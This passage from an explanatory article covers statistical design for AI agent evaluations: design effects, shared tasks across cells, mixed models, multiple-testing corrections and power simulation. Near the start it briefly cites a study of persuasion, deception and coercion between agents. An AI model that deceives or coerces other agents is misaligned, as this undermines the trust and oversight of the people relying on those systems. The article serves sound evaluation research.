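To keep the risk of an empty cell below 1%, an evaluator needs about 230 runs at a failure rate of 2% and 4,600 at 0.1%. Pooling results across models can also help. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between agents, started from a pilot in which the agents approved only 4.8% of requests at baseline. In its power simulation, tests of a single combination of two models and an environment couldn't reliably detect effects below 40 points. The paper therefore bases its main conclusions on averages over 18 pairs of models, although these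 averages can't show which pair is dangerous.

### Ten runs of one task

So far, every run has been independent. In practice, evaluators often run the same task several times, and a task that fails once is likely to fail again. As with the 30 answers to each Fermi question, the evaluator has to divide the number of runs by a design effect. It depends on m, the number of runs per task, and on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks:

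design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 100 tasks with ten runs each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 runs therefore give as much information as 1,000/5.5, or about 180, independent runs, which is just enough to detect the 12-point excess. Running each of 180 tasks once would work as well, with less than a fifth as many runs.

An intraclass correlation of 0.5 is realistic for agents. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, 2025) mostly ran agents 64 times per question. They found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, whose questions require tools and several steps, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents. They advise using a fixed budget to add questions before adding repeats. But one of their standard error formulas assumes that all runs are independent. With 64 runs per question and an intraclass correlation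 of 0.6, its error bars would be about six times too narrow for conclusions about new questions.

NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population they represent, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). For a fixed set, the only uncertainty is how the agent's results vary from run to run, so error bars that also account for the choice of questions would be too wide. A company that will run an ensemble on the same 100 tasks every night can reasonably use the smaller error bars, but most evaluators want to know about tasks they haven't seen.

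Even with a fixed set of tasks, small interactions take many runs to detect. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of 500 software tasks. An agent's overall score typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes through the benchmark, and setting the model's sampling temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. They calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes nine passes per agent, or 9,000 runs in total. An interaction contrast combines four noisy scores instead of two, so detecting a 2-point interaction takes 18 passes per cell. Across the four cells, that is 72 passes, or 36,000 runs.

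### The same tasks in every cell

The two-by-two experiment described earlier used a different set of 250 tasks in each cell. Running the same tasks in all four cells takes no more runs and usually gives a more precise contrast. The evaluator computes a contrast for each task from its four failure rates, then averages over tasks. If a task's failure rate is higher by the same number of percentage points in every cell, the increase cancels, because the contrast adds it twice and subtracts it twice.

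Miller gives the variance for two models that answer the same questions. Extending the formula to four cells, with T tasks and m runs per task in each cell, gives

variance = (ω² + W/m)/T

where W is the run-to-run variance on a single task, added over the four cells, and ω² is how much the true contrast varies from task to task. Difficulty that affects every cell equally doesn't appear in either term. Here is the effect on the coder-reviewer experiment, with 100 tasks, ten runs per task in each cell, and ρ = 0.5:

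| Tasks | Standard error of the contrast | Independent runs per cell with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks in each cell | 4.3 points | 180 |
| Same tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between cells | 3.2 points | 330 |
| Same tasks, with a correlation of 0.8 between cells | 2.3 points | 650 |

The correlation here is between the tasks' true failure rates in any two cells. It is unlikely to reach 1 because some tasks may cause only the weak pair to fail, and those tasks would have a much larger contrast than the rest.

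Using the same tasks also makes repeated runs more worthwhile. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that run-to-run noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant when Wang ignored the pairing and used one answer per problem. With pairing and averaging over many answers per problem, 2 to 4 points was enough. Adding tasks first is still good advice, because for a fixed total number of runs, new tasks reduce the variance at least as much as repeats do, though the advantage is slight when ω² is small.

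One way to get an interval is to bootstrap whole tasks, as described earlier, keeping each task's runs from all four cells together. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design problems, also resamples the runs within each task. This extra step tends to make the interval slightly too wide, because the tasks' averages already contain the run-to-run noise. No bootstrap works well with very few tasks. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), which tests how agents cope with different software interfaces, had only eight groups of tasks for its interaction analysis and doesn't treat the result as confirmatory.

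The alternative is a mixed model, which is a regression with an extra term for each task:

log-odds of failure = b₀ + b₁ × coder + b₂ × reviewer + b₃ × coder × reviewer + task effect

The interaction is b₃, on the log-odds scale. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used a model of this type to test whether web search affects accuracy differently in a chatbot and its programming interface. With a single effect per task, the model lets tasks differ in difficulty but assumes that b₃ is the same for all of them. If b₃ varies, the standard error will usually be too small for conclusions about new tasks, so the model should let the coder, reviewer and interaction effects vary by task too. Estimating well how much b₃ varies requires repeated runs.

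More tasks can't make up for a narrow choice of models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks on which models ran inside various scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. On the nine benchmarks in one leaderboard, most of which used only two scaffolds, even adding infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarly, an experiment with one strong coder and one weak coder can provide strong evidence about those two models, but very little about weak coders in general.

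### Testing many interactions

Larger factorial experiments need fewer runs in each cell, because every run contributes to many comparisons. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) tested a single agent in 432 combinations of five features, with five runs of each combination on each of four scientific tasks. The agent received one of four levels of information and one of three amounts of time, and each of those 12 combinations had 180 runs per task, spread over the settings of the other three features. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. But pooling the 180 runs averages over the other features, so it could miss an interaction that reverses when one of them changes.

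The number of possible interaction tests grows with the number of factors. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 triples. If none of these 165 interactions exists, testing each at the 5% level still produces about eight false positives on average.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 165 tests, an estimate must be 3.6 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. Detecting a 12-point interaction then takes about 460 runs per cell instead of 180, a fairly modest increase for so many tests. Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/165, the next with 0.05/164 and so on, gives the same protection and never detects fewer interactions. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, which suits an evaluator who will retest those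 findings.

Estimates that pass a corrected threshold can still be exaggerated. With 250 runs per cell, the threshold is about 13 points, so a true 12-point interaction passes only if its estimate is too high.

Shrinkage deals with this by pulling every estimate towards zero, or towards the average of all the interactions. Suppose the true contrasts for the 45 pairs have a standard deviation of 3 points around zero, and each estimate has a standard error of 3.6. The share of each estimate to keep is

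3²/(3² + 3.6²) ≈ 0.4

so an observed excess of 12 points becomes about 5. The evaluator can estimate the 3 from the data, since the 45 estimates should vary more than their standard errors alone would explain. The method gives better estimates on average, but it assumes that the interactions come from one bell-shaped distribution. If 44 pairs have no interaction and one pair shares a serious bug, shrinkage will understate the interaction that matters most.

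A company about to deploy one pair can avoid most of these problems by preregistering a single contrast, which means writing down the pair, the scale and the analysis before collecting data. It can then test at the full 5% level with only 180 runs per cell, but it must treat the other 164 interactions as exploratory, however striking they look.

### No interaction found

A non-significant test may mean that the interaction is small or that the experiment was too small to detect it. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) tested, in its preregistered main analysis, whether forcing agents to keep to their roles changes accuracy more for some models than for others. None of the interaction contrasts were significant after Holm's correction (the smallest adjusted p-value was 0.17), but only the comparison between gpt-oss and gemma-4 had enough power to detect an interaction of plausible size. The other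 comparisons therefore provide little evidence for or against an interaction.

To claim that an interaction is small, the evaluator has to choose a margin and show that the contrast lies inside it. Say the company decides in advance that an excess or shortfall smaller than 5 points wouldn't affect its choice of models. The standard method, called two one-sided tests, checks whether the data rule out a contrast of −5 or lower and a contrast of +5 or higher. If each test uses the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% interval fits between −5 and +5.

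Suppose the four cells fail in 2%, 6%, 8% and 12.8% of runs. The contrast is 0.8 points, and V is 0.261:

| Runs per cell | Standard error | 90% interval | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.2 | −4.5 to 6.1 | not shown |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | −1.9 to 3.5 | yes |

An ordinary test detects no interaction in either experiment, but only the larger experiment supports the claim that any interaction is smaller than 5 points. If the true contrast is exactly zero, an experiment needs about 870 runs per cell to have an 80% chance of supporting that claim. Halving the 5-point margin would quadruple the number of runs needed.

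If the company worries only about extra failures, it can run just the upper test, which needs about 630 runs per cell. *Callability Is Not Operability* uses a one-sided test like this, with a 10-point margin, for one of its outcomes.

Researchers can easily overestimate the statistical power of their design. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a planned experiment with 288 pairs of runs, each repeated three times. After allowing for clustering, the estimated effective sample is 400 to 550 pairs, enough to detect differences of 8 to 10 points. Testing equivalence within the planned 5-point margins would take about 1,500 pairs. The authors said in an earlier draft that the experiment could detect differences of 4 to 5 points, but they now say that figure doesn't follow from their formula.

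The margin also applies to only one scale. In the example, the weak pair's 12.8% is almost exactly the additive expectation but about half the multiplicative one.

### Simulating the experiment first

The formulas above leave out a good deal, such as empty cells, tasks that vary in several ways at once, and corrections for multiple tests. Simulation can include all of these. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a guide from a Cambridge research unit, describes the basic idea: generate random data many times, fit the model each time, and count how often the interaction is significant. For agents, the steps could be:

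1. Write down the failure rates expected in the four cells if the interaction is the smallest one worth detecting. Write a second set with no interaction on the scale of the planned test.
2. Choose the number of tasks and the number of runs per task in each cell.
3. Use a pilot to estimate how much tasks differ in difficulty and how much the contrast varies between them. Without a pilot, try several values.
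4. Give each simulated task its own four failure probabilities, adjusted so that their averages over many tasks match the rates from step 1.
5. Draw a pass or a failure for every run.
6. Analyse the simulated data exactly as planned, including the bootstrap or mixed model, any correction for multiple tests, and the rule for cells with no failures.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 about 2,000 times. The share of significant results is the power, accurate to within about 2 percentage points.
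8. Repeat the whole simulation with the no-interaction rates. About 5% of the results should be significant. A much higher share means that the analysis produces false positives, perhaps because it ignores the clustering or because the model doesn't fit the scale.
9. Change the number of tasks or runs until the power is high enough, then fix the design.

The code is worth testing on a case with a known answer. With 180 different tasks per cell, one run per task and the original coder-reviewer rates, it should report power close to 80%.

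The evaluator should also choose a stopping rule before seeing any results. Someone who checks after every batch and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 will get far more than 5% false positives. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of how requirements get lost when agents hand work to one another, has a preregistered plan with 144 pairs for its first hypothesis. That is enough to detect a difference of about 12 points even at the strictest corrected significance level. The plan describes another of its tests as weakly powered, and it rules out adding samples after seeing the results.
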